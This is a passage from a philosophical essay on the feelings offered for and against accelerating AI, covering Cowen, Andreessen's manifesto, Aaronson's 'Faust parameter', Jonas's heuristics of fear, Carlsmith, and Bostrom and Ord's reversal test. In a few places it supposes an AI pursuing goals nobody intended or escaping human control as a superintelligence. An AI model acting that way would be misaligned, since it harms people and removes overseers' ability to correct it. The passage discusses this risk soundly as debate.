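In his remark about self-confident civilisations on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wonders whether a society that shrank from more intelligence might perish even without AI. He seems to treat nerve as a general trait, so that a country too timid for AI will probably be too timid for much else. Ming China is a popular example of lost nerve because its court stopped sending great fleets into the Indian Ocean after 1433, and the Portuguese arrived there by sea in 1498. But the court also had an expensive northern frontier to defend, and historians still argue about why the voyages ended.

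People can also hold back without losing confidence. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on precautions and went back to work. By 1978 biologists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. A society may even need confidence to wait, since it has to trust that it can use the time well.

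Plato's *Laches* contains a difficult case for anyone who urges others to take risks. Socrates asks the general Laches about men who dive into wells without knowing how. Laches thinks they are braver than trained divers, but he also believes that courage is admirable and foolish daring is not, and he can't reconcile these views. Aristotle resolved the problem by placing courage between cowardice and rashness. In his account, a brave person fears the right things to the right degree, and someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or waves, would be mad.

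On Aristotle's account, people have to know whether a risk is worth taking before they can tell whether taking it is brave. Cowen therefore can't use courage to show that the risk from AI is worth taking. Courage is good to have whether we speed up AI or slow it down, and caution sometimes requires more of it. Coxon, for example, gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies to say that the company was going too fast.

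### Ambition and defiance

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) presents feelings like these as a creed. Andreessen wrote it mostly in one-line paragraphs and used the words "We believe" more than a hundred times. The manifesto follows the order of a revival meeting. He first tells readers that they have been lied to about technology and that others want them to be "miserable about the future". Then he brings "the good news", sets out the beliefs, names the enemy and invites those who don't yet share the beliefs to join, promising that the water is warm.

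Most of the feelings Marc Andreessen recommends in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" are those of a conqueror. He praises ambition, aggression, pride, bravery and "leaps into the unknown". He describes the romance of trains, skyscrapers and microchips, and imagines builders as heroes who map new territory and bring the spoils home to their community. He calls human beings the apex predator and says they have put lightning to work.

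Some of these feelings are fitting. Vaccines and electric light are great achievements, and people who take them for granted overlook that. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* calls accelerationism an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. A young engineer who hears only that her work destroys jobs and corrupts children may do better work and be happier after reading someone who admires what she does.

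But Andreessen also tells frightened people that their fears are unwarranted and that humans "will always be the masters of technology". Techno-optimists have little to be brave about if that is true. And if the future really is unknown, he can't promise that humans will stay in charge. The dispute about advanced AI is mostly about whether they will, and he offers no argument specific to AI on that point.

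Andreessen explains his opponents' fears with Nietzsche's idea of *ressentiment*, the bitterness of people who feel weak and turn their weakness into a moral standard for everyone else. He lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he describes as a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. Some critics of technology probably are bitter, but that doesn't make them wrong, just as Andreessen's own motives, which include large investments in technology companies, don't make him wrong. He also says he absolutely rejects resentment, although his document begins by accusing others of lying.

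Andreessen calls for technology to be a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown", and says only that he is paraphrasing a manifesto from another time and place. The original is the 1909 Futurist manifesto by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whom he lists among his patron saints. Andreessen replaced Marinetti's "poetry" with "technology". Marinetti and his friends loved speed, machines and struggle, and they were eager for Italy to enter the First World War. The painter Umberto Boccioni and the architect Antonio Sant'Elia enlisted, and both were dead by the end of 1916. Marinetti later became a fascist. Borrowing a line from him doesn't make anyone else one, but the Futurists' exhilaration was no guide to whether the war was a good idea.

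Andreessen expresses a deeper worry by quoting Nietzsche at length on the Last Man, a contented creature who avoids every hardship and no longer wants to create anything. A perfectly safe society might produce such people, a real danger that cautious people seldom mention. But this is a strange argument for AI, because machines that solve every problem could also leave people with nothing difficult to do. Andreessen himself fears that a guaranteed income would turn people into zoo animals. He expects technology to create more human work, but if he is wrong, faster AI may bring about the society he fears sooner.

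### Curiosity and the Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while working at OpenAI on ways to make its models safer, including a method of marking AI-written text so that people could identify it. People kept telling him that companies such as OpenAI were endangering humanity, but he still wanted language models to exist, and he decided that a central reason was curiosity and wonder. He wrote that for a million years only humans had been able to hold an intelligent conversation, and now there was "a second type of conversing entity". He asked how anyone could stop being fascinated for long enough to be angry.

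He then imagined an AI that could settle the great open problems of mathematics, find the true quantum theory of gravity and explain consciousness. He would not want the answers if human extinction were sure to follow. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

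In March, Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that this figure was the risk he would accept, not an estimate of the danger, as some readers had thought. His estimate happened to be similar. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He concluded that research should proceed "with extreme caution", so he is only a mild accelerationist.

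The Faust parameter is useful because people must state how much risk of catastrophe they would accept to satisfy their curiosity. Someone whose limit is 0.02 would accept at most a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe for a 98 per cent chance of getting the answers. If they weigh gains and losses by probability, they must consider the catastrophe 49 times as bad as the answers are good, because 0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49. Although this limit may sound low, a 2 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and most people have never agreed to risk their lives for a theory of quantum gravity.

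Real AI also justifies less risk than the imaginary one. If it had only an even chance of answering the questions, the same person's limit would fall to about 1 per cent. People could also still get the answers later. Suppose that waiting ten years would make them worth a tenth less. This person would lose 50 units in a catastrophe, counting the lost answers, and 0.1 units from the delay, so avoiding the delay would justify an extra risk of only 0.1 ÷ 50, or 0.2 per cent. Curiosity is therefore a much better reason to build advanced AI eventually than to build it soon, except for someone old or ill who expects to die before the answers arrive.

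Curiosity is a fitting response to AI, and Aaronson's enjoyment of it was plainly good for him. Curiosity is also useful, because curious people want to look inside these systems and find out why they behave as they do. But studying existing models can satisfy much of that curiosity.

In the second post, Aaronson gave his "emotional answer" to friends who wondered why he wasn't terrified. School bullies and unimaginative administrators had made his childhood miserable, and he had spent his life opposing people who fear others' intelligence. Now he felt he was being asked to bully a clever alien that hadn't hurt anyone. His sympathy does him credit, but it fits AI only if the comparison holds. The bullies had no good reason to think a boy who liked mathematics was dangerous, whereas people who worry about AI base their fear on how engineers train it and on what it might do with goals nobody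 intended. Aaronson foresaw this objection and added an argument that wisdom and monstrous goals rarely go together. If that argument succeeds, it would make his sympathy fitting.

### Choosing in order to find out

The philosopher L. A. Paul has probably given the best defence of stepping into the unknown for its own sake. She writes about transformative experiences, which change people in two ways. They teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise, such as the taste of durian, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*. They also change what people care about, as having a child often does.

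Such experiences cause trouble for the usual theory of rational choice, which tells people to judge how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is. In Paul's favourite example, a person is offered the chance to become a vampire, and her friends, who have already accepted, say it is wonderful. But nobody can know what being a vampire is like before becoming one (Paul, 2019), and the friends' praise is doubtful evidence because they now have a vampire's tastes. The person therefore can't calculate which life she would prefer, or tell whether her present tastes or her future ones should count.

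Paul's solution is that the person can ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, instead of guessing how pleasant the new life would be. Discovery has value of its own, even if some of what she discovers is painful. She may also reasonably prefer the life she has, so Paul's view permits choosing the new life but doesn't require it.

A future shared with superintelligence looks like a transformative experience for humanity. Nobody can say what it would be like, and people who grew up in it might value it in ways that seem strange now. If nobody can add up its expected pleasures and pains, perhaps humanity can choose it to find out what it is like. This would explain why some accelerationists find the unpredictability itself attractive, and it makes their attitude look more reasonable than a taste for danger.

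The argument is weaker when other people's lives are at stake. The would-be vampire risks her own future, but AI developers also risk the futures of people who have turned the offer down or never heard of it. *Choosing to be changed* raises a similar objection even to private choices, because someone who decides only by asking what she would discover leaves out her moral reasons and the commitments that make her who she is. For example, a father who wants to become a vampire should also consider what it would mean for his young children.

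Aaronson partly answers this in his earlier post, where he asks who gave past inventors the right to release the printing press, cars and electric power, with all the upheaval they caused, and by what right anyone could now take AI away from people who want it. He is right that no important technology could pass a test of unanimous consent, and that a ban would also impose one group's choice on others. But then both sides owe the public reasons that other people could accept. Wanting to see what happens is a good reason for a personal choice like taking up durian, but a poor reason to give a stranger who might die as a result.

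Extinction doesn't fit Paul's argument, because nobody would be left to make the discovery. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul grants that people can reject some experiences, such as being eaten by sharks, without trying them. Her argument can therefore help someone who hesitates because the future would be strange, but not someone worried that it might contain no people.

### Acceptance

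Cowen writes on Marginal Revolution that thinking of the upheaval as unavoidable helped him "come to terms with current AI developments". The ancient Stoics offered the same kind of consolation. They compared a person to a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog will travel the same road whether it trots willingly or is dragged, so it may as well trot. Epictetus, who had been a slave, told his students to distinguish what was up to them from what was not, and to stop wishing the latter were different.

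In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche resolved to learn to see what is necessary in things as beautiful, and he called this attitude *amor fati*, love of fate. In *Ecce Homo*, written in 1888, he described it as wanting nothing to be different, in the past, the future or all eternity, and as loving what must happen rather than merely putting up with it.

For someone who has no influence over AI, acceptance of this sort may be fitting and healthy. A nurse in Lisbon can't stop a data centre in Texas, and she will probably sleep better if she stops raging at it. But acceptance suits only what a person can't change. An accelerationist who thinks that advanced AI will come anyway has a reason to be calm about its arrival, but not a reason to hasten it.

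Amor fati also means loving whatever happens. If governments ban superintelligence next year and the ban holds, a consistent follower of Nietzsche would have to love the ban as fate too. Anyone who loves fate only when it brings fast AI progress is expressing a preference about AI. Andreessen leaves amor fati out of his long quotation from Nietzsche and tells his readers to rebel against the status quo. That is more coherent than praising rebellion and submission together, as accelerationists do when they celebrate builders who shape the future and then say nobody can stop that future.

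The Stoics knew that fatalism could become an excuse. Their critics argued that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers call this the lazy argument. Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, answered that some events are fated together, so you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor. Mowshowitz gave Cowen much the same answer when he said that he would work on aeroplane safety. By Epictetus's test, whether to train a larger model is up to the head of an AI company.

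### Hope, and beliefs that help to make themselves true

Hope suits an unknown future better than acceptance does, because people can hope only for what is uncertain. On the usual philosophical account, a person who hopes for something wants it and thinks it possible but not guaranteed. Spinoza concluded that hope always comes with fear, since anyone unsure of a good outcome must also be able to imagine missing it. A hopeful person may therefore think disaster quite likely, whereas an optimist expects things to go well.

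Andreessen closes with a line he credits to Deutsch, about a "duty to be optimistic" because the future is open and everyone is responsible for it. The idea comes from Popper, whose version also says the duty is to fight for a better world instead of prophesying evil. Popper was urging people to act, not predicting that things would turn out well. That duty applies to AI safety researchers as much as to AI entrepreneurs, and it is hard to reconcile with telling frightened people that the future is bright.

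In *Radical Hope* (2006), Jonathan Lear describes a hope for something that nobody can yet picture. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, lived through the end of the buffalo herds and of the way of life that depended on them. Courage for a Crow warrior had meant particular deeds in battle, which no longer made sense on the reservation. Plenty Coups still trusted that his people could have a good life, although he had no idea what it would consist of, and Lear argues that he was right to. This is the closest philosophical model for the accelerationist's trust in an unimaginable future. But Plenty Coups didn't choose the destruction of his world, and the hope that helped the Crow survive a catastrophe would be a terrible reason to cause one.

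William James made the boldest claim for hope, that it can improve the odds. In "The Sentiment of Rationality" he imagines being stuck in the Alps, where his only way out is a dangerous leap. He will jump well if he trusts himself, but if he doubts, he will hesitate, jump badly and fall. His belief that he can make the leap therefore helps make it true. James later ended his address "Is Life Worth Living?" by telling his listeners, "Be not afraid of life", and Hammond (2021) compares him to an officer addressing his troops.

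James was more careful than some of his admirers. According to the study guide *The Will to Believe by William James*, his best-known lecture concludes that faith based on desire is permissible only "in truths dependent on our personal action". The climber's confidence also has to improve his chances, and he must have no better way down. Suppose he makes the jump 60 per cent of the time when he doubts and 80 per cent when he is confident. If he has to jump, he should be confident. But if a path gets climbers home safely 95 per cent of the time, he should take it, even if he feels confident about jumping.

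In AI, the effects of confidence depend on what people are confident about. A researcher who believes alignment is solvable will probably work harder on it than one who has given up, so her belief may be partly self-fulfilling. But someone who believes there is nothing to solve has no reason to work on it. Confidence that a product will succeed may help a start-up raise money and hire good engineers without making the product any safer.

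James wrote "The Will to Believe" partly as a reply to the mathematician W. K. Clifford. In Clifford's story, a shipowner suspects that his old ship needs repairs but talks himself out of his doubts, and he lets it sail full of emigrants, sincerely believing they will be safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the man was guilty of their deaths and would have been just as guilty had the ship arrived safely. James defended belief beyond the evidence only where evidence can't settle the question. The shipowner could have had his ship inspected, and his confidence did not make it any safer. AI companies can also test their models, even if the tests leave much unanswered, so they are closer to the shipowner than to the climber.

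James had another example, which accelerationists rarely use. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they rely on each other, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If all the passengers believed that the others would resist with them, they would resist, and nobody would attempt the robbery. On this reasoning, believing that companies and governments can agree to slow down might help them do so, and Cowen's remark that international cooperation isn't an option might help prevent an agreement.

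### Belonging

Verdon founded e/acc partly to cheer up his friends. In *The Automation Race*, a December 2023 New York Times column, Roose quotes him as saying that people he knew who worked on powerful technologies got depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". He wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were heroes.

He and his allies also made it fun. They met in late-night audio chats on Twitter, swapped memes and mocked the "decels". In November 2023, a few hours after an OpenAI event for developers, hundreds of people packed into a San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open". The musician Grimes played a DJ set near a banner that read "Accelerate or Die", and a start-up gave out fliers announcing that the messenger to the gods was available. Outsiders laughed at how many labels people in the AI debate gave themselves, and one joke collected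 by Studio Dirt called the labels "pronouns for tech people".

The jokes made the movement easy to join and hard to argue with. Someone could put "e/acc" in a profile without defending any particular claim, and a critic who took "Accelerate or Die" literally looked humourless. Joking also let Sam Altman tell Beff Jezos "you cannot out-accelerate me" without committing OpenAI to anything.

It is reasonable to feel warmth towards friends, and company is good for lonely people who work late, but neither has any bearing on whether advanced AI is safe. Belonging to a group can even make that question harder to think about, because members who begin to doubt the group's view may lose friends if they change their minds. The same is true of people who worry about AI, who have their own parties, shared houses and private jokes.

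The 2026 LessWrong post *the slow death of the accelerationist* said that e/acc was mostly dead and that Twitter and the popular technology podcasts hardly mentioned it. By this account, members had enjoyed feeling that their belief in AI set them apart, and they lost that feeling once everyone agreed that AI mattered. People had also begun to associate AI with job worries and an endless stream of mediocre apps. A commenter suggested that the movement had faded because it won and got the unregulated industry it wanted. Both explanations are guesses about a loose online crowd. But if the enthusiasm faded while AI was advancing faster than the enthusiasts had hoped, some of it probably came from belonging to the group.

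### Working without despair

Aaronson's friends among the rationalists, the circle around LessWrong, kept asking him how he could defend OpenAI. When he asked whether they wanted him to stop his safety work there, they said that they loved it and that he should carry on. In his second post, he recalls that they only wondered why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated" while doing it. Sadness is fitting if the danger is as great as they believe, but it wouldn't necessarily have been good for him, and it wouldn't have improved his work.

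A person can become so frightened of the future that she stops saving, studying or trying to change anything, and if enough talented people do this, the problems they feared are less likely to be solved. Accelerationists tell such people to be hopeful, build something and enjoy the strangeness of the age, which is good advice however dangerous one thinks AI is.

Yudkowsky gave similar advice from the opposite extreme. In a 2022 post about dying "with dignity", he wrote that he expected humanity to fail at alignment, but that people should keep working and take satisfaction in anything that improved the odds, even slightly. He disagreed with James about belief, and thought people could accept that the odds were terrible and still do the work. He warned readers against basing their plans on a comforting assumption, because those plans would be useless if the assumption were false.

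Someone who follows this advice might spend the day building a faster model, testing one for dangerous behaviour or lobbying for a treaty. Any of this work could have given Verdon's depressed engineers the sense of purpose they needed.

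## Feelings offered as reasons for caution

People who want AI slowed down also appeal to feelings, mostly fear of what may come, attachment to what already exists, and grief at the prospect of losing it. Like courage and curiosity, these feelings can be warranted without being good for the people who have them. Showing that a feeling is warranted, or that it is good for people, is not enough to settle AI policy.

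### Jonas's defence of fear

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known defence of fear as a guide to technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) summarises his view that earlier moral philosophers all assumed that the human condition was fixed, that actions had effects only nearby and soon, and that people could not seriously damage nature. Technology has made these assumptions false. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1980) added that the effects of technology are often irreversible and accumulate.

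Like Cowen, Jonas thought nobody can foresee where powerful technologies lead, but he drew the opposite conclusion. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes Jonas's rule "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He based this rule on a stricter principle, that nobody may gamble with the existence or the "essence" of humanity as a whole. He would therefore also have objected to a future in which people survived but technology had badly distorted what they were.

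Jonas's rule could mean that losses deserve extra weight. The earlier gamble on advanced AI had an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. Someone who counts losses double gets 40 − 40 = 0, and anyone who weights them more heavily should refuse. But if Jonas meant a flat ban on risking humanity, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be enough to stop a project. Nobody could follow such a ban, since almost anything might conceivably lead to extinction.

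A ban also doesn't help when every option risks everything. An accelerationist can argue that, without AI, humanity may die out in a pandemic. Jonas partly foresaw this problem. He allowed a leader to stake everything to avoid a total disaster, but never to improve a life that was already tolerable. On this view, wealth and knowledge can't justify a risk of extinction, but protection from a greater risk of extinction might. Accelerationists would have to show that humanity is more likely to go extinct without AI than with it.

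Jonas also valued fear as a way to find out what matters. People often learn what they care about by imagining its loss, so he wanted moral philosophers to consult fears before wishes. Someone who can't define a good society may still recoil from a society where machines make every important decision, and so discover how much she cares about people governing themselves. But people can also recoil from something just because it is unfamiliar. Many found the idea of "test-tube babies" disturbing in the 1970s, and millions of families have since had children through in vitro fertilization.

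People fear their own violent death without being taught to, but hardly anyone feels afraid for the people of 2200. Jonas thought everyone had a duty to imagine what might happen to those people and to let themselves be moved by the thought. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, explains that Jonas thought this necessary because technology separates people from the consequences of what they do, which tempts them to feel innocent.

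Claremont Review of Books' *Technology philosophy and faith* quotes his complaint that alarmists prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them later because things "did not turn out so bad after all". The complaint is fair, but the same argument could let a false prophet avoid ever admitting a mistake. The remedy is to check whether the warning changed what anyone did. For example, programmers repaired a great deal of software before the year 2000, but countries that did much less also had few failures.

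Some of Jonas's political remarks are frightening. He considered whether only a well-meaning tyranny could impose enough restraint, and whether it might need to deceive the public. Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as warnings meant to make people change voluntarily before anyone forces them to. Even so, a fear that officials create by lying is not evidence of danger, because people would feel it whether or not the danger was real.

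### Roeser on what calculation leaves out

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defends the use of emotion in judging much more ordinary risks. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so a certainty of one death counts the same as a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) and earlier work, Roeser argues that this leaves out whether people agreed to a risk and whether those who bear it also benefit. Indignation and sympathy can draw attention to both. She sees emotions as partly judgements of value, which can be right or wrong and which people can correct through reflection. She rejects the common view of them as crude gut reactions that reason must overrule.

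Suppose test pilots and the villagers below a badly built dam face the same 1 per cent chance of death. The pilots chose their work and earn good money from it, while nobody asked the villagers. Someone who felt the same about both cases would be missing a moral difference between them. Coxon's charge of gambling with people's lives was partly a complaint about consent, and it would still have some force if the odds were good.

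Indignation doesn't help anyone estimate the odds, however. A ban can provoke it too because, as Aaronson noted, bans also impose a choice on people who never agreed to it. Roeser's argument therefore supports giving the public a real say in decisions about AI more directly than it supports any particular pace of development.

### Researchers who left

Others had left AI laboratories before Coxon and said that they were afraid. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". When he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and hoped to study poetry. He warned in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from AI and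 other threats.

Such people know more than most about the technology, so their fear is some evidence of danger. But many of their colleagues have seen much the same things and stayed, and people who aren't afraid rarely publish letters saying so. The most useful part of this testimony is what the writers saw themselves. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly noticed how hard it was, both for himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. Other employees can confirm or dispute that, but he was no better placed than many outsiders to judge the state of the world.

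### Attachment to what exists

Fear of extinction doesn't explain all the unease about AI. Some people would feel a loss if machines took over writing novels or proving theorems, even if the results were better. The socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Rescuing Conservatism" that such feelings can be reasonable. Carlsmith's *On green* retells Cohen's example of All Souls, his Oxford college. If someone offered to knock it down and replace it with a better college, Cohen thought its existence would be a reason to refuse. Anyone who wanted only to increase the amount of value in the world would accept every such offer. Cohen thought this treated valuable things as containers, to be thrown away once people had a fuller one.

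The reason he gave doesn't support preserving injustice, which he didn't think worth conserving, and a strong enough opposing reason can outweigh it. Few people would refuse a cure for leukaemia to preserve the present traditions of nursing.

Carlsmith describes a broader attitude, which he calls "green" after a colour in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. It involves respect for things one did not make. He imagines someone casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber, and feels that the act would show a lack of respect. The usual explanations of what is wrong with it are that the tree might be useful to medicine, that other people might enjoy it, or that animals might depend on it, but he isn't thinking about any of these when he looks up at a redwood. He doesn't suppose that the tree is conscious, and it seems strained to him to say that it has rights.

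He finds something similar in the grief over the northern white rhinoceros. Keepers wept when the last male, Sudan, died in March 2018, leaving two females who could not bear young. They loved this species in particular, as people love their own dog or language, and weren't mourning all the possible species that never evolved.

Carlsmith thinks concern about AI risk is more "green" than many worried people realise. He sees a misaligned AI as rather like an invasive species, and the fear as a conservative one, that too much will change too quickly. But he has serious doubts about the green attitude. It can make people complacent about preventable suffering, and he thinks people who held it were probably wrong about economic growth and nuclear power. Appealing to nature doesn't settle what to do with the redwood either, because a person with a chainsaw is as much a part of nature as the tree.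 He guesses that much of the future's value will come from more radical change.

Respect for what one did not make could even extend to a superintelligence. Carlsmith imagines meeting an alien emissary billions of years old. He would fear it but also want to approach it with humility and attention. He points out that love and wonder depend on something outside oneself that one doesn't fully control. This attitude is close to what Aaronson felt about language models, and to the pleasure some accelerationists take in an unpredictable future. Someone who holds it might want to protect an old forest and also to welcome a new kind of mind.

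In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people now care about depends on humanity continuing. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more babies are born. Scheffler thinks people would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher whose work might take fifty years to produce results would have little reason to continue, and a historian might also wonder what her work was for. Scheffler concludes that people depend more than they realise on strangers who don't yet exist.

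In replies printed in the same book, Harry Frankfurt objected that music and friendship would still be worth having for their own sake, and Susan Wolf thought people might still find meaning in caring for each other. But even if Scheffler is only partly right, the prospect of extinction harms people who will be dead before it happens, and grief about it is fitting. His argument doesn't show how likely extinction is, or whether AI raises the risk. It also gives a reason to worry about successful AI, because if machines do all the research, the cancer researcher loses her part in the project, although she may not mind if she is pleased enough about the cure.

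### The reversal test

Accelerationists can suspect that attachment to the present is often just status quo bias, a preference for the present state because it is the present state. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) shows how strong this bias can be by describing a study in which California electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service chose to keep it, as did about 58 per cent of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group wanted the other group's service.

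Bostrom and Ord were writing about safe ways to raise human intelligence, but they meant their test to apply more widely. If someone thinks that either increasing or decreasing a quantity would make things worse, she must believe that the present amount is a local optimum, meaning that a small change either way does harm. Few possible amounts are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Under the test, she has to explain why it is, and if she can't, her preference is probably status quo bias.

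Applied to the speed of AI progress, the test is a problem for fewer people than one might expect. Coxon thinks faster would be worse and slower would be better, while Andreessen thinks the opposite. Neither believes the present speed is best, so neither has to justify preferring it. The test is a problem for people who would oppose both a slowdown and a government programme to double the pace. They also have to say which pace they mean, because it keeps changing. Someone who was content with the speed of progress in 2023 and is equally content with today's much faster one may simply be getting used to each new pace.

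Worried people have more to explain when the quantity is AI's capability. Many of them would be sorry to lose software that predicts the shapes of proteins, but they don't want AI to become much more powerful. They can answer that they don't need to think the present level is the best one to be wary of leaving it. Benefits may grow gradually with capability, while the danger rises suddenly at the point where people can no longer correct a system. Nobody knows where that point is, but people have at least survived the present level. Bostrom and Ord accept an argument of this form if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. They also grant that their reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to include an optimum.

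Small risks add up, even if, as an accelerationist might reply, each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. If each of twenty steps has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is about 18 per cent, because the chance of avoiding disaster at every step is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 0.82. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what people gain along the way.

The gains may be enormous and hard to foresee. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could hardly have foreseen literature or humour. But the tribe was considering greater intelligence for itself, whereas AI developers are creating it in something else, whose aims might differ from ours. Neither philosopher treats the test as a reason to hurry with AI. In *The Precipice*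 (2020), Ord estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to answer the objection that any change has drawbacks. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise people's intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and surely they should use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd for them to poison themselves again to prevent this. They end up in the same condition as if they had used the therapy without ever being poisoned, which suggests that using it would have been good even without the poison.

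Bostrom and Ord's reasoning can be applied to AI by supposing that an earthquake destroys chip factories and halves the speed of progress. Engineers then find a more efficient way to train models, which would restore the old speed. Later the factories reopen, and progress will run at twice the old speed unless the engineers give up their new method. On this reasoning, someone who would use the method and then keep it has a strong reason to want faster progress today.

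A person who fears AI can reject the new method at the start and welcome the slower pace. The test is harder for someone who would use the method and later abandon it, because she is defending a particular speed. That can be reasonable. Bostrom and Ord see little to gain from making everyone four inches taller, since people have designed clothes and buildings for the present range of heights. But lawmakers and safety researchers already struggle to keep up with AI, so the present pace doesn't seem to suit them especially well.

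People worried about AI can also use the test to argue for limits. Suppose a discovery doubles the speed of AI progress, and governments limit computing power to bring progress back to its earlier speed. Later the gains from the discovery run out. Anyone who would still keep the limits has a reason to want them now.

The double test works less well for AI than for intelligence, because AI progress accumulates. By the time the factories reopened, researchers would have had several more years to work on alignment, so someone could reject double speed now and accept it then without being inconsistent.

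### Replies to the tests

Bostrom and Ord think people exaggerate transition costs, because a society bears them once and keeps the benefits. This argument is less convincing when applied to the speed of AI development. If progress stays fast, workers may have to retrain repeatedly, and how hard that is depends on how much warning they get. A translator with fifteen years' notice can retire or learn another trade, but with only one year she may have to take whatever work she can find. Transition costs are therefore a much better reason to slow AI down than to ban it permanently.

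The reversal test works best when people can undo a bad decision, and some losses can't be undone. Bostrom and Ord also assume from the start that their treatment is medically safe, whereas the safety of AI is disputed. A society that develops AI too slowly can speed up later, although this won't help anyone who has died in the meantime. It may be unable to slow down again if it loses control of a superintelligence.

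Cohen would deny that the preference is a bias. A biased person misjudges which option is better, but Cohen could agree that the new college would be better and still want to keep the old one. Parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for a more talented child, and they would have kept the other child if they had had that one instead. They can have these preferences without misjudging which child is more talented. Jacob Nebel developed this defence in *Ethics* in 2015, arguing that if Cohen is right, some of what looks like status quo bias is rational.

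Bostrom and Ord anticipate part of this. They mention an experiment in which about 90 per cent of students randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar declined to swap it for the other, and they grant that growing fond of a mug needn't be irrational. But they think someone making an ethical judgement has to do more than report what she likes. Cohen would answer that he is doing more, because wanting a valuable thing to last is part of valuing it properly. Clarke (2016) argues on separate grounds that the test is useful in fewer cases than its inventors claimed, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

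Cohen's argument supports preserving colleges, languages and perhaps humanity itself, but not the present speed of AI progress, which nobody cherishes. People who grow up in a transformed world will be attached to that world, so our attachment to this one doesn't show that theirs would be worse.

### How fear can mislead

Frightened people tend to notice how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. Someone who vividly imagines extinction may likewise feel almost the same whether she puts the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent, although those risks could justify very different policies.

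Fear of one danger can also push people towards another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI could make a similar mistake if they gave a government or a single company so much power over it that nobody could hold that government or company to account.

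Horror can lead people to favor speeding up AI as well as to urge caution. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky from 1996, when Yudkowsky was still an accelerationist. Yudkowsky listed torture chambers, disease, old age and 150,000 deaths a day, declared that he had "had it with this planet", and made reaching superintelligence as fast as possible his provisional purpose in life. He had reason to feel the world's suffering so intensely, but he couldn't tell from that feeling whether a superintelligence would end the suffering or destroy everything else.

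Fatalism is a different danger. Fear, like hope, requires uncertainty, so someone who is sure of doom feels despair instead. Jonas wanted fear to make people take responsibility, and he rejected what he called "idle pessimism". A person who puts the risk at 20 per cent has much more reason to try to prevent disaster than one who puts it at 100.

### Living with the fear

People who fear AI have written a good deal about how to live in the meantime. Many of them quote C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about the atomic bomb, in which he says "let that bomb when it comes find us doing sensible and human things". His examples include teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis.

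Sharing these feelings also helps. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky printed an email from his partner, who had seen GPT-4's exam results on the day her young daughter lost a tooth. She wrote that it was all going too fast, and that she worried her message would deepen his grief but didn't want them each to suffer alone.

In the same month, Zvi Mowshowitz advised worried readers not to make any choice that would ruin them if the world carried on as normal, such as running up debts they couldn't repay or giving up on a career. He thought a normal life was worth living even for someone who expected disaster, and that people who wanted children should have them.

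## What psychological studies and surveys show

Psychologists and pollsters have measured many of the feelings that accelerationists and people worried about AI appeal to. The polls are about AI itself, but some of the psychological studies are decades old and concern nuclear power, electric shocks or film clips, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### Dread and the unknown

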